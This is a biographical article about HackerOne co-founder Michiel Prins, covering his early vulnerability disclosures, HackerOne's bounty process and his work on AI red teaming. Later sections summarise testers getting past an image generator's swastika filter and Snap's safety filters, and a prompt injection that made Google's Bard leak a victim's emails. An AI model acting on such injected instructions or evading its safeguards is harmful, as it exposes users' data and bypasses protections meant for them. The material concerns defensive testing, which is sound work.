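# Michiel Prins: from Dutch ethical hacker to HackerOne co-founder

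## Early hacking, Online24 and the Hack 100, as the founders tell it

Michiel Prins is a Dutch security researcher and one of the four founders of HackerOne, a San Francisco company through which organisations pay outside hackers to report security flaws. He is now its senior director of product management, according to the company biography *Michiel Prins*. Before HackerOne, he ran a small security firm called Online24 with Jobert Abma, a childhood friend who also co-founded HackerOne.

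A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that lets someone do something its owner did not intend, such as a student reading the whole class's grades. An ethical hacker looks for vulnerabilities to get them fixed. In a penetration test, a system's owner pays someone to try to break in for a limited time and report what they find. Other ethical hackers look without an invitation and have to decide what to do with what they find. Coordinated disclosure, which older sources call responsible disclosure, means reporting a vulnerability privately to the owner and leaving time for a fix before making it public. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report.

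### Learning to program, and to break programs

The story of Prins's first steps with computers comes mostly from Abma, who told it in WePresent's *A chat with the friendly co-founder of HackerOne, Jobert Abma*. A neighbour kept bringing broken electronics to the garage where the two boys spent their time, and they took the devices apart to see how they worked and whether they could repair them. Abma particularly remembers a pair of walkie-talkies. At six, neither boy could understand how a voice travelled between the handsets without a wire.

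When they were 11, they got a CD with Visual Basic, a tool for building programs largely by dragging parts into place, and found a 600-page book about it in the library. They typed out the book's examples and tried to make them run. Over the next two years, they spent most of their spare time writing software and, once they had discovered the internet, building websites. Whenever one of them built something, the other usually found a way around the protection and then explained how. Abma says their epiphany was that they were better at finding such holes than at writing programs.

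Attacking each other's work was also legal, unlike attacking anyone else's. Abma recalls that a person who told a company "I hacked you, and this is what I found" could expect prosecution. Dutch law makes *computervredebreuk*, roughly computer trespass, an offence. In *Helpende hackers*, a book of Dutch disclosure cases, van ‘t Hof (2015) wrote that even people who hack unpaid to make the internet safer risk arrest for this offence. In practice, much depended on who received the report. Van ‘t Hof describes managers who passed a report to the legal department, which then had a lawyer pursue the person who wrote it.

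A friendly owner could reduce the danger but not remove it. HAN, a Dutch university of applied sciences, now invites such reports and promises not to take legal action against people who keep to its conditions. But HAN warns in *Responsible disclosure* that their actions may still be punishable and that the public prosecutor keeps the right to prosecute. Few organisations offered even this limited protection when Prins and Abma were teenagers.

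### Online24 and the cake offer

Abma told WePresent that when he and Prins were 17, their internet provider wrote to both sets of parents about strange traffic on the line and suggested that a virus was to blame. The parents knew what their sons were doing and proposed that they start a company and charge for it. So the boys went with their fathers to the chamber of commerce in Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, and registered Online24. Clients could hire the pair to hack their systems and report the results in writing.

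Companies were reluctant to let two teenagers do this, so the pair offered to buy cake for everyone at a company if they could not find a vulnerability in its site within 30 minutes. If they succeeded, they wanted a meeting. Abma says they never bought anyone cake, and that by age 19 they had contracts with the Dutch government, banks and some smaller firms.

HackerOne's own version, *The HackerOne Cake Story* by Briones, a member of its communications staff, describes the two as 18-year-old university students who had been hacking for six years. It also gives the time limit as 30 minutes, and adds that the offer ran for a year and a half, again without a single cake. The ages need not conflict, since Abma gives 17 as their age when they registered the company and places the offer some time later. Abma told the story differently in Business Insider's *This 25-year-old hacker earned $80,000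 in 8 months moonlighting* (2016), where the limit is 60 minutes and the parents insist on a company only after their sons have had a run-in with a software vendor.

All three versions go back to the founders or their company, and none names a business that took up the offer, so the only evidence for the perfect record is their word. It is plausible, though, because Abma told WePresent that any vulnerability counted, however small, and websites of that period had plenty. The business seems to have gone well. Abma told Business Insider that at 19 and 20 the two were earning roughly $10,000 a week between them. HackerOne also lists Twitter, Facebook, Evernote and Airbnb as clients of the firm, but doesn't say what Online24 did for each.

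### The Blackboard research

One piece of work from these years is better documented, because people outside the company wrote about it at the time. In Abma's first year at Hanze University of Applied Sciences in Groningen, he and Prins examined the software the school used for homework and grades, and found a security hole that gave them access to everyone's grades. They told the vendor and, as Abma recalls, heard nothing. They then told the university, which got the vendor to fix the hole and hired the pair for a larger test. That contract paid their tuition, but it also led the vendor to send them a cease-and-desist letter.

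Abma did not name the software, but it was almost certainly Blackboard, a system that universities use for coursework, exams and marks. Hill (2011) interviewed Online24 by telephone and gives the dates in *Analysis of Blackboard Response to Recent Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities*. A Dutch university had discovered flaws in Blackboard and hired Online24 to investigate, and Prins and Abma led the work. On 19 February 2010 they delivered a confidential report to the university and to Blackboard under a non-disclosure agreement. By September they still had no confirmation that Blackboard was dealing with everything in it. On 22 September they published a risk analysis to warn other European universities. It put the number of vulnerabilities at 84 and left out the technical details. Blackboard sent a team to Amsterdam the next month to discuss the problems. When Hill spoke to Online24 on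 4 October 2011, the firm was still waiting to hear that Blackboard had fixed them all.

This is close to a textbook case of coordinated disclosure. The two reported privately, waited seven months, and then published a warning without the details an attacker would have needed. The case also shows the method's weakness, which is that the owner may be slow to act.

Abma was 25 in the spring of 2016, so he was 17 around 2007 or 2008. By February 2010 the university was dealing with Online24 as an established firm. These dates fit the story Abma told WePresent, in which the company came first, better than the one he told Business Insider.

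Blackboard's chief architect, Bob Alcorn, told the Dutch news site Webwereld that the vulnerabilities were very common in web-based applications and that the newest version of Blackboard was less exposed to some of them. In *Blackboard security research paper*, on the forum of the competing system Moodle, Hunt linked to the study and wondered what a similar one would find in Moodle. Dan Marsden, another Moodle developer, replied that Online24 had tested version 8 of Blackboard with its sixth service pack, which would be a little unfair if the seventh was already out. Prins acknowledged to Webwereld that version 9.1 had dealt with a number of the problems, but said Blackboard still had a long way to go.

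Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen soon tested that judgement. In March 2011, van Eekelen, Ben Moussa and colleagues (2013, *Blackboard Security Assessment*) found that version 9 had fixed many of the old bugs but still let a student take over a teacher's session. The student could put a short script in the title of a discussion board post. When the teacher opened the board, the teacher's browser ran the script and sent the student the session token, which Blackboard used to recognise a logged-in user. With that token the student could read coming exams and change marks. Van Eekelen had found this flaw himself, and Online24 had not reported it. In July the team tested a later service pack and found new holes just as easily, and Radboud's board decided to stop holding graded tests in Blackboard.

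So Prins was right about version 9.1, and there is better evidence for it than his own. Van Eekelen and colleagues also credit Prins and Abma of Online24 with finding the 84 vulnerabilities (85 in another passage), and their bibliography lists a 2010 paper on Blackboard's security with Prins as first author. They write that Blackboard appointed a director of security in August 2010 as a result of the Online24 report. If so, the confidential version must have prompted the appointment, because the public one came out a month later.

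### Degree and other early jobs

Prins has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Hanze, according to HackerOne. The source for the rest of his early working life is *Michiel Prins*, a profile on the organisation-chart site The Org. It dates his studies to 2007–2011 and includes three jobs: research on vulnerability scanners (programs that search systems for known flaws) at the Dutch security company Fox-IT, an internship at the mobile app developer Codigy, and a security engineer post at Factlink, where he worked on security architecture and penetration testing. HackerOne's biography mentions none of these jobs, and they are best treated as likely but unconfirmed.

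The Factlink job matters most because Merijn Terheggen, another HackerOne founder, ran the company. The Org's *Merijn Terheggen* lists him as Factlink's founder and chief executive from September 2009 to June 2012, building a platform against online misinformation. If both profiles are correct, Prins had worked for Terheggen before they founded a company together, and that may be how two students from Groningen came to work with an entrepreneur in Silicon Valley. But the profiles come from the same site, so neither really confirms the other.

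### The Hack 100

In 2011 Prins and Abma drew up a list of 100 technology companies to try to hack, though nobody had hired them to do it, and called it the Hack 100. According to Nicole Perlroth's 2015 New York Times article *HackerOne connects hackers with companies, and hopes for a win-win*, they soon found a vulnerability in every company on the list, including Facebook, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Twitter.

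They then alerted executives at the companies, and nobody called the police. About a third ignored them, another third thanked them curtly but never fixed the flaw, and the rest rushed to fix it.

Other reporting from the time makes the replies plausible. A press article that the mailing list Information Security News circulated in January 2012 said that many businesses ignored unsolicited tips from well-meaning hackers, and that some threatened the hackers with legal action. Prins and Abma fared well by comparison. The score of 100 out of 100 is harder to judge, because Perlroth does not report how long the two spent on each company or how serious the flaws were. A flaw that exposes customer data is much more serious than one that leaks an error message.

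Perlroth follows only the Facebook case from start to finish. Prins and Abma emailed Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, about a vulnerability in the company's systems. Sandberg thanked them, printed the message, handed it to Alex Rice, who ran product security, and told him to fix it. Rice invited the two hackers to lunch, worked with them on the fix and paid them a $4,000 bounty. A year later he joined them as the fourth founder of HackerOne.

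Facebook was an unusually good company to report a flaw to. The digital-rights group EFF praised it as one of the first to publish a policy meant to reassure people who report vulnerabilities. *Facebook offers rewards to security bug hunters* (2011) dates the start of its bounty scheme to 29 July of that year, with a minimum of $500 for the first person to report a qualifying flaw. Martin (2011), in *Facebook bounty hunters paid*, reported that Facebook paid out $40,000 in the first three weeks, including $5,000 for one especially good report. The $4,000 for Prins and Abma was eight times the minimum and close to that $5,000, so Facebook evidently took the flaw seriously. Perlroth gives no month for the payment, so it may have come before the scheme or through it.

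The reliability of this account depends on its sources. Perlroth wrote in June 2015, when HackerOne was a young company with investors and an appealing story to tell, and she quotes neither Prins nor Abma directly. Rice could have confirmed the Facebook part from Facebook's side, but by then he was also a HackerOne co-founder. No list of the 100 companies or the flaws appears to be public.

Companies' own thank-you pages fill only part of the gap. Apple (2012) credits "Jobert Abma of Online24" in March 2012, among people who had reported potential security issues in its web servers. Apple gives credit only after it has dealt with an issue, so the credit could be for the Apple entry from the Hack 100 or for something Abma found later. Prins is not on Apple's list for that year. Facebook kept a similar page, and Hopkins (2012), in *Please hack us, says Facebook*, counted 109 hackers on it in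 May 2012, but the count doesn't show whether Prins was one of them.

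## HackerOne's founding and the jobs Prins has held there

### What the four founders brought

Prins, Abma, Terheggen and Rice founded HackerOne in 2012. Prins and Abma brought hacking skills and experience of reporting flaws to companies that had not asked for such reports. Terheggen, a Dutch entrepreneur living in Silicon Valley, became the first chief executive. Rice had experience receiving reports from hackers. Hackett (2015) reports in *HackerOne, a computer bug bounty firm, raises $25 million* that Rice helped set up Facebook's bounty programme in 2011 and had recruited a fifth of his team through it by the time he left a year later.

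Rice told Hackett that companies used to get an email from a stranger, with no background or context to base trust on. HackerOne planned to act as an intermediary between the two, giving companies a system for receiving reports and handling the payments and tax forms.

The Org dates Prins's start at HackerOne to August 2012. In July 2015, the company wrote in *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* that the platform had received its first report 20 months earlier, around November 2013. HackerOne also launched the Internet Bug Bounty, which Microsoft and Facebook funded, in November 2013.

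### What happens to a report

Each customer on HackerOne runs a programme that sets out which systems hackers may test and what bounties, if any, the customer pays. Suppose a hacker finds that a script typed into a profile page runs in the browser of anyone who views the profile. This is the same kind of flaw that let students take over a teacher's session in Blackboard. The hacker writes down the steps to reproduce the flaw, adds evidence such as a screen recording, and explains what an attacker could do with it.

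According to HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, the platform acknowledges a report at once, and triage usually takes two to four business days. Triage means checking whether a report is real, new and serious before engineers work on it. Customers can triage reports themselves or pay HackerOne to do it. When HackerOne does it, an automated system now makes the first check. If analysts cannot reproduce the flaw, they ask the hacker for more information, and the report closes automatically if the hacker doesn't answer within 30 days.

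The analysts also check for duplicates. If someone else has already reported the script flaw, the second report normally earns no money, because a bounty requires a previously unknown vulnerability. For a new and valid report, the analyst writes a summary for the customer and suggests a severity using CVSS, a common industry scoring system. The analyst also suggests a payment from the customer's price table, as HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* explains. The customer makes the final decision on both the severity and the payment.

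The customer's engineers then write a fix, and the customer may ask the hacker to test it. Customers typically pay the bounty about two weeks after submission, though some pay only once they have fixed the flaw.

A hacker can ask to publish a report only after it has closed, and the customer decides in advance how such requests work. Some customers allow no publication, while others keep a report private unless they explicitly agree to publish it. Under the most open setting, a report on a fixed flaw becomes public after 30 days unless the customer objects.

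These rules are stricter than the ones Prins and Abma followed with Blackboard, when they published their warning without waiting for the vendor to agree. Under the guide, they would have needed the customer's approval and could not have formally requested it until the report was closed. HackerOne also bans hackers from threatening to publish to get paid. This protects customers from blackmail but gives hackers less leverage over slow customers.

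### Reputation and private programmes

Anyone can send in a report, and many are invalid. When HackerOne launched its scoring system, it wrote in *Introducing Reputation* that on average only 19% of reports to its programmes were valid. Facebook's team had been getting more than 20 invalid reports for each valid one.

Every hacker starts with 100 points. HackerOne's *Reputation* gives the current rules for what happens when a report closes:

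| Outcome of the report | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid flaw, now fixed | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report, sent before the fix | +2 |
| Accurate, but nothing needs doing | 0 |
| No reproducible flaw | −5 |
| Duplicate of a valid report that was already public | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |

A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual bounties. If a programme's bounties average $500 with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of $300, a bounty of $800 or more earns 50 points, anything else above $500 earns 25, a bounty from $200 to $500 earns 15, and a smaller one earns 10. A newcomer who receives $600 from that programme for a first valid report therefore goes from 100 points to 132. If the programme's average were $2,000 and its standard deviation $1,000, the same bounty would take the newcomer only to 117. The comparison starts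 after a programme has paid ten bounties; until then, each one earns 10 points.

If a hacker's score falls, the platform limits how many reports they can send in a given period. A high score can bring invitations to private programmes, which accept reports only from invited hackers. Reputation alone used to decide who was invited, according to HackerOne's *Fair and Transparent Hacker Invitations*. The weakness of this method was that reputation is a running total, so a hacker with ten valid reports and ten useless ones still gains 20 points, before any bounties.

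HackerOne now also looks at two other measures, Signal and Impact. Prins explained in HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* that Signal measures how often a hacker's reports are valid and Impact measures how severe the findings are. According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, a hacker needs an established reputation, a Signal of at least zero and no conduct violations to qualify for an invitation to a private programme. Qualifying doesn't guarantee an invitation, because HackerOne checks each day whether a programme has received its target number of reports over the past 30 days and invites more hackers only if it has not.

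Public programmes can use the scores too. Node.js, a widely used open-source project for running JavaScript, asks for a Signal of at least 1.0, but newcomers without a record can still send it a limited number of reports.

The scores seem to have helped. In *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, HackerOne reported that the share of reports leading to a fix rose from 14% to 20% after it introduced reputation, and to 23% after it began limiting hackers with low scores. (The company doesn't explain why this starting point is lower than the earlier 19%.) The platform was growing fast, so other changes may also have contributed. The gap between public and private programmes was much larger, with 53% of reports rated valid or at least reasonable (a group that includes duplicates of real flaws) in public programmes, compared with 85% in invitation-only ones.

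Both these posts carry the byline "HackerOne Team", so the scoring system has to be credited to the company, though Prins may well have worked on it.

### The 20% commission

Perlroth is clear that in 2015 HackerOne charged customers 20% on top of each bounty, although Hackett calls the fee a cut of the bounty, which could suggest that it came out of the hacker's money. On a bounty of $4,000, the sum Facebook had paid Prins and Abma, a customer would have paid HackerOne an additional $800.

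HackerOne's software was free at the time, according to Darrow (2015), in *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne*. A customer who received no valid reports therefore owed HackerOne nothing, whereas its rival Bugcrowd charged an annual fee. But commissions brought in little. A 20% commission on the roughly $3 million that hackers had earned by June 2015 comes to $600,000 over the platform's whole life to that point. The company had 50 employees by then, so it must have been relying mostly on the $34 million it had raised from investors.

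Bounties were meant to give hackers a financial reason to report flaws to the companies affected instead of selling them elsewhere. Perlroth reported that criminals and governments paid six-figure sums for serious flaws, and that one American agency had paid half a million dollars for a way into Apple's iOS. Apple would have paid nothing for the same information.

They could not match those prices, though. Roberts (2017) put HackerOne's average bounty at around $500, with one recent payout as high as $30,000. A $500 bounty would hardly sway a hacker willing to sell an iPhone exploit to the highest bidder, but bounties could reward people who already preferred not to sell. Perlroth gives the example of Olivier Beg, an 18-year-old who had earned over $40,000 through HackerOne. Beg turned down $3,000 from a government broker for a simple WordPress bug because a seller cannot know who will use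 it or how.

Some research supports this doubt. eWeek's *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* describes a study that modelled the incentives of everyone involved in making and fixing software. The study found that bounties work, but mainly by removing easy-to-find flaws. Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer, agreed that bounties alone were not the most efficient way to reduce the supply of flaws available to attackers.

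Moussouris later became a leading critic of how companies use bounties. In Dark Reading's *Why Bug-Bounty Programs Are Failing Everyone*, she objects that many organisations start a programme before they have basics such as a list of their own systems, training for developers and a process for fixing flaws. She calls the result "bug-bounty Botox". These organisations pay to learn about flaws and then can't deal with them. Moussouris now runs her own security company, Luta Security, so she also has a commercial interest in the argument.

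But HackerOne's own people have described much the same problem. Terheggen told Darrow in 2015 that a "frighteningly large number" of companies with systems on the internet were not equipped to receive vulnerability reports. He meant this as a reason to buy HackerOne's help, and the platform does make reports easier to receive and sort, but it cannot supply the engineers who write the fixes. A later post on HackerOne's blog reports that submissions had risen 76% while unresolved critical vulnerabilities had grown 25-fold, which suggests the objection still holds.

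### Growth

In early June 2015, Perlroth reported about 1,500 hackers on the platform, around 9,000 fixed bugs and more than $3 million in bounties. Later that month, Hackett reported nearly 10,000 bugs and also put bounties at more than $3 million. HackerOne dates the 10,000th bug to 2 July. Some accounts wrongly cite Hackett's article for a total of only $1 million in bounties. The higher figure also fits better with the nearly $5 million that Darrow reported that November.

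The next spring the US Department of Defense used HackerOne for a pilot called Hack the Pentagon. Over 24 days, hackers found 138 vulnerabilities in the department's websites and earned a little over $70,000. They earned about $510 per vulnerability, close to the average Roberts gave a year later. The customer mattered more to HackerOne than the money, because a bank would find it harder to call inviting hackers in reckless if the American military had done it.

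By 2019 HackerOne had helped fix more than 120,000 vulnerabilities for 1,400 organisations and had passed on $62 million to hackers, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019*. Total payments to hackers reached $100 million in May 2020. In October 2025 the company reported $81 million in bounties in one year, 13% more than the year before. That is more than hackers earned in the platform's first five or six years combined. All these totals come from HackerOne, directly or through reporters.

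### Prins's jobs at the company

HackerOne has had three chief executives, and Prins was not one of them. Terheggen held the post until November 2015, when he moved to working with customers and Mårten Mickos, who had run the database company MySQL, replaced him. In September 2024 HackerOne (2024) announced Kara Sprague as the next chief executive. Sprague still held the post in November 2026, when Zorz (2026) published the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*.

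Prins has moved between product work and work with customers at HackerOne. The best source for the early years is The Org, which lists him as a product leader there since August 2012. So he probably ran product development at first, but there is no good evidence that his formal title was "head of product".

He later led professional services, which helps a software company's customers set up and use what they have bought. The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle lists him as head of professional services on a page that includes a January 2022 funding round, so he probably still had that role then. A biography on the data-management site Dataversity, still online in November 2024, calls him senior director of professional services. Outside sites are often slow to update such pages, so he may have changed jobs well before that.

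Prins's work for customers is better documented than its dates. Notes for a Provoke Media podcast describe him helping organisations build disclosure processes and set up bounty programmes, and mention Uber, Slack, Lufthansa, General Motors and the Department of Defense. They do not link him specifically to Hack the Pentagon.

By December 2024 HackerOne's *Our Leadership* listed Prins as senior director of product management. He still had that title in January 2026 and, according to his company biography, in July 2026. He does not set the company's product strategy, which is the job of Nidhi Aggarwal, whom HackerOne appointed chief product officer in June 2025 (HackerOne, 2025). Prins does not sit on the board of directors, though Rice does. He has stayed closer to daily work than Abma, whose title by July 2026 was technical advisor, according to HackerOne's *Jobert Abma*.

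Little of HackerOne's product work is credited to Prins by name. The clearest example is a change to the leaderboard, the company's public ranking of hackers, which he explained in *Hacking in the Age of AI*. The leaderboard would now show individuals separately from collectives, including those that rely on AI, because the two work in fundamentally different ways. He also said the company was looking at ways to show hackers' specialised skills and make it easier to form a collective. He presents the change on the product's behalf, but the post does not identify who designed it. He and Abma also signed a HackerOne blog post about the first $100 million in bounties, a milestone that SecurityBrief's *Michiel Prins stories* dates to 28 May 2020.

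Forbes put Prins and Abma on its 30 Under 30 list for 2017, in the technology category, according to the podcast notes in *Jobert Abma* (Brush, 2017).

The Org also lists Prins as a member of the supervisory board of CSIRT.global, a volunteer organisation that scans the internet for known vulnerabilities and warns the people at risk. Computable (2022) reported that CSIRT.global was started by the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose director was Chris van ’t Hof, the author of a book on Dutch disclosure cases. But Computable does not mention Prins, and his seat remains uncertain without confirmation from CSIRT.global.

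## What Prins has written and said about testing AI systems

Prins came to AI through his company's existing business. When customers began adding chatbots and image generators to their products, they needed to know how these could go wrong, and HackerOne already had thousands of people who enjoyed finding ways to make software fail. It sells this work as AI red teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Prins helped write the company's early guide to the practice and has since explained it in webinars and a podcast interview.

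### The Twitter contest

HackerOne had tried something similar before chatbots became popular. In 2021 Twitter was using an algorithm that cropped photos around the part it predicted people would want to see first. Users noticed that it chose white faces over Black ones. Twitter (2021) shared the model and its code, and from 30 July to 6 August it invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for other harms. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams of Twitter's machine learning ethics team led the contest, which paid out $7,000 according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). HackerOne collected the entries and passed on the prize money.

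The winner of Twitter's competition found that its image-cropping algorithm preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, according to Arab News' *Twitter competition reveals bias in image-cropping algorithm* (2021). The algorithm also marginalized elderly people, disabled people and Arabic script, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021).

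Twitter kept this separate from its normal bug bounty and warned that it would close any bias report sent there as not applicable. A biased crop isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense, because nobody has broken in and the software is running as its owner built it.

In a review that Machine Learning Times republished, Twitter says it began moving away from automatic cropping in May 2021, two months before the contest opened. HackerOne's later statement that the contest's results had informed improvements to make the algorithms more equitable is therefore doubtful, though the entries may have taught Twitter something about bias. Twitter's announcement thanks HackerOne and does not mention Prins.

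### The playbook

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, directing the Secretary of Commerce and other officials to develop guidelines to help AI developers, especially those of powerful general-purpose models, run red-teaming tests (Feffer et al., *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). A later executive order revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

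*An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Dane Sherrets (an innovations architect at HackerOne) and Prins, uses the order to explain why companies should test their AI. The post is undated but describes the order as recent, so it probably dates from the last two months of 2023. It is the most detailed text on AI testing with Prins's name on it, though there is no way to tell which parts he wrote. All the quotations in it come from Sherrets and another colleague, Josh Donlan, who called crowdsourcing the best way to secure AI.

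The playbook adapts the bug bounty in several ways. In an ordinary programme, hackers have little reason to help each other, since duplicate reports rarely earn a payment. Rice and colleagues instead recommend a hand-picked team of 15 to 25 people who work together. They report that teams with a mix of backgrounds and experience have worked best, including some people skilled at prompting language models and others who are simply curious. They offer no figures, but the reasoning is sound, because one tester may overlook an insult that is obvious to someone from the group it targets.

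Testers are also paid differently, with a fixed fee for taking part plus rewards for particular results. Rice and colleagues say only that this combination has been the most effective. One likely reason is that the fixed fee also covers time spent attacking a safeguard that holds. The customer would like to know that it held, but a pure bounty would pay nothing for finding that out.

Most engagements last 15 to 60 days, which the authors attribute to how quickly AI changes. The same reason could justify testing with no end date. At least a handful of customers have chosen this, and the authors think it goes well with a bug bounty.

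A hacker can start on a website knowing little more than its address. Rice and colleagues think AI testers need to know more, so the testers and the customer first have to agree on what the system is for, where it will run, what protections it has and which parts to test. Sherrets's reason is that an image generator on a social network faces very different threats from a chatbot in a medical setting. For example, a picture of an open wound might be useful to a nurse but unacceptable in a teenager's feed.

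Most of this work happens in private because safety problems are sensitive, though the paper cites the Twitter contest as a successful exception. Because testers may have to look at a lot of disturbing material, they must be at least 18 and give explicit consent. The paper also recommends regular mental health support and breaks.

### What the figures show

The main evidence in the playbook is a single engagement for an unnamed customer. A team of 18 made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. After the first day, the pace fell by about three quarters, to an average of roughly six a day.

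This is what one would expect if the testers found the easiest failures first, but they may also have worked fewer hours later on. Rice and colleagues do not report the hours or estimate how many failures remained. The number of duplicate reports would have helped with that estimate, because the larger the share of reports that repeated a teammate's finding, the fewer failures probably remained.

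The paper doesn't give the severity of the findings either, which matters because one set of usable weapon instructions is more serious than a hundred rude answers. It also has no comparison group, so the customer's own staff might have found just as much in the same two weeks.

Even the number 100 is hard to interpret, because many different prompts can produce the same harmful output. In its current service, HackerOne pays for each new way of triggering the same problem, according to its *H1 AI Red Teaming*. If the playbook's team counted findings this way, 100 findings could come from a handful of weaknesses.

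The paper describes only one finding in any detail, in which a tester quickly got past strong protections against generating images with a swastika. It says the model is now far more resilient to this kind of abuse, but reports no retest. The figures are therefore good evidence that a small team can find many failures quickly, but weak evidence about how safe the system was afterwards.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, is a better-documented customer. Its safety team had picked eight categories of harmful imagery to test for, including violence, sex, self-harm and eating disorders, according to HackerOne's *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. Snap and HackerOne turned these into a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the customer names the outcomes it fears and pays testers who produce them. They changed the prices during the exercise to keep the testers interested. HackerOne's chief executive,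 Sprague, reports in *AI Security vs. AI Safety* that twenty-one researchers took part, which fits the team size in the playbook. Snap got data for evaluating the model later and a repeatable way to test its filters. HackerOne's accounts do not include how many images the researchers produced in each category, which would reveal the most about the filters.

### AI safety and AI security

Sprague also says Prins described the difference between AI safety and AI security well in "a recent webinar", but does not name it. It was probably *Is Your AI Deployment Risky?*, which Prins gave with Leonard Tang, co-founder of the AI testing company Haize Labs. Security Buzz's *Is Your AI Deployment Risky?* (2025) lists a showing on 25 June 2025. HackerOne's *Is Your AI Deployment a Risk Waiting to Happen?* summarises the conversation, defining AI security as protecting an AI system from the outside world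 and AI safety as protecting the outside world from the AI system. Prins and Tang added a third term, AI reliability, for whether the system behaves as expected.

HackerOne uses Snap's exercise as its example of safety. The concern was that the image generator would show users something harmful, even if nobody had broken into anything. Its example of security is Google's chatbot Bard, which Google let read users' emails and documents in 2023. Within 24 hours, three hackers, Joseph Thacker, Justin Gardner and Roni Carta, showed that an attacker could use this access to steal a victim's emails. They used prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into material that an AI system reads so that it does what the attacker wants. Google paid them $20,000. Both examples come from HackerOne's unsigned page on the distinction between safety and security, so Prins can't be credited with choosing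 them.

The distinction is useful because the two problems often need different testers and different fixes, but it is not sharp. Sprague lists revealing sensitive information among the harmful outputs that AI safety should prevent, although the stolen emails in the Bard case count as a security failure. Tang suggested that the categories overlap because small changes to an AI system's input can produce wildly different outputs, which causes problems in all three.

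Others draw the line between AI safety and AI security differently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, point out that people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably, which causes confusion. The choice of definition can also have political consequences. When the American and British governments began to treat AI safety mainly as a security matter in early 2025, experts warned that a narrow definition could leave out bias in AI decisions, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). The Twitter contest had looked for such bias, and Sprague counts it as a safety risk.

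In the webinar summary, Prins says that "AI systems aren't static", because each new model, system prompt (a company's standing instructions to its AI) or connected tool brings new risk. He therefore wants companies to keep testing beyond the playbook's usual 15 to 60 days. He also advises them to work out in advance what risk means for their own organisation: "You really don't want to be caught not doing your homework." Prins and Tang both sell testing, so they gain if people follow this advice, but the argument for repeated tests is still good because a safeguard that works with one model may fail with the next.

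In *Deploy GenAI with Confidence*, a HackerOne webinar with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Prins said he had seen creative people with no training in AI get past clever protections, probably while testing an AI system for the first time. The company therefore likes to mix "fresh eyes and expert eyes", he said in HackerOne's *8 AI Cybersecurity Concepts Every CISO Must Know*. Snap was similarly surprised that many of its testers knew little about AI and still got around its safety filters. Both reports come through HackerOne, and neither compares how often beginners and experts succeed, so they show that beginners can be useful but not what share of a team they should make up.

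His best-known interview on the subject is probably episode 391 of the podcast Enterprise Security Weekly. The video is dated 26 January (Enterprise Security Weekly, 2025), six days after Biden's order was revoked. In their description in SC Media's *AI Red Teaming Comes to Bug Bounties*, the hosts introduce AI red teaming as HackerOne's latest service. They present bug bounty platforms as a natural place for companies to get help with testing at scale, but warn that the work is unlike anything bug hunters have done before. These are the hosts' words and not necessarily his. No transcript appears to be public.

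### Objections to AI red teaming

Many critics doubt that "red teaming" has a definite meaning in AI. Feffer and colleagues call the description in Biden's order "strikingly vague". After a large public contest in 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objected that the term had come to mean little more than typing prompts into a chatbot. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a real attacker and may try to steal data or break into a network. CSET warned that different companies would use the term for different things, so a "red-teamed" model is not necessarily safe or secure.

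The playbook is a partial answer, because HackerOne's customers know roughly how many people will test the system and for how long, and have agreed on what to look for. But each customer sets its own goals, so "100 valid findings" for one company can't be compared with 100 for another.

Another problem is that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. CSET (2024) reports that participants in a follow-up contest the next year had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce a bad result. They tested one model against a document describing how it was supposed to behave, and judges read every report by hand. Rice and colleagues don't explain how often a failure had to recur to count as valid.

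Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more basically, in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, that AI red teams look for flaws in models and neglect the systems and people around them. They think the work should begin before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. They also want lawyers, ethicists and domain experts to take part, and don't think the aim should be to collect as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible.

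Rice and colleagues do look beyond the model, since they ask about its purpose, its users and where it will run, and Prins's call for continuous testing addresses some of the criticism. But the customer has usually decided to build the system before HackerOne's testers arrive. The testers can show that a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they aren't hired to decide whether the hospital should have one. A capture-the-flag exercise is also very close to what Majumdar and colleagues object to.

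Private testing also means that if one customer keeps a finding to itself, other companies that use the same model may never hear of it. Majumdar and colleagues note that the same failure may affect several AI systems, and they want a shared way to pass reports to everyone concerned. They also want legal protection for people who test AI in good faith. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a policy under which its customers can promise not to sue such researchers, though only for AI systems the customers own or control (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This resembles the promise that HAN makes to people who report ordinary vulnerabilities.

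### The service in 2026

By 2026 HackerOne had turned the playbook into a more standard product. According to HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, engagements now last 15 or 30 days, after about a week of preparation, and the company chooses testers from more than a thousand researchers who focus on AI. The playbook gave a figure of over 750 such specialists, of whom just over 90 had taken part in an engagement. Choosing testers for their AI skills makes it easier to match them to a customer's problem, but it could leave less room for the fresh perspectives Prins values.

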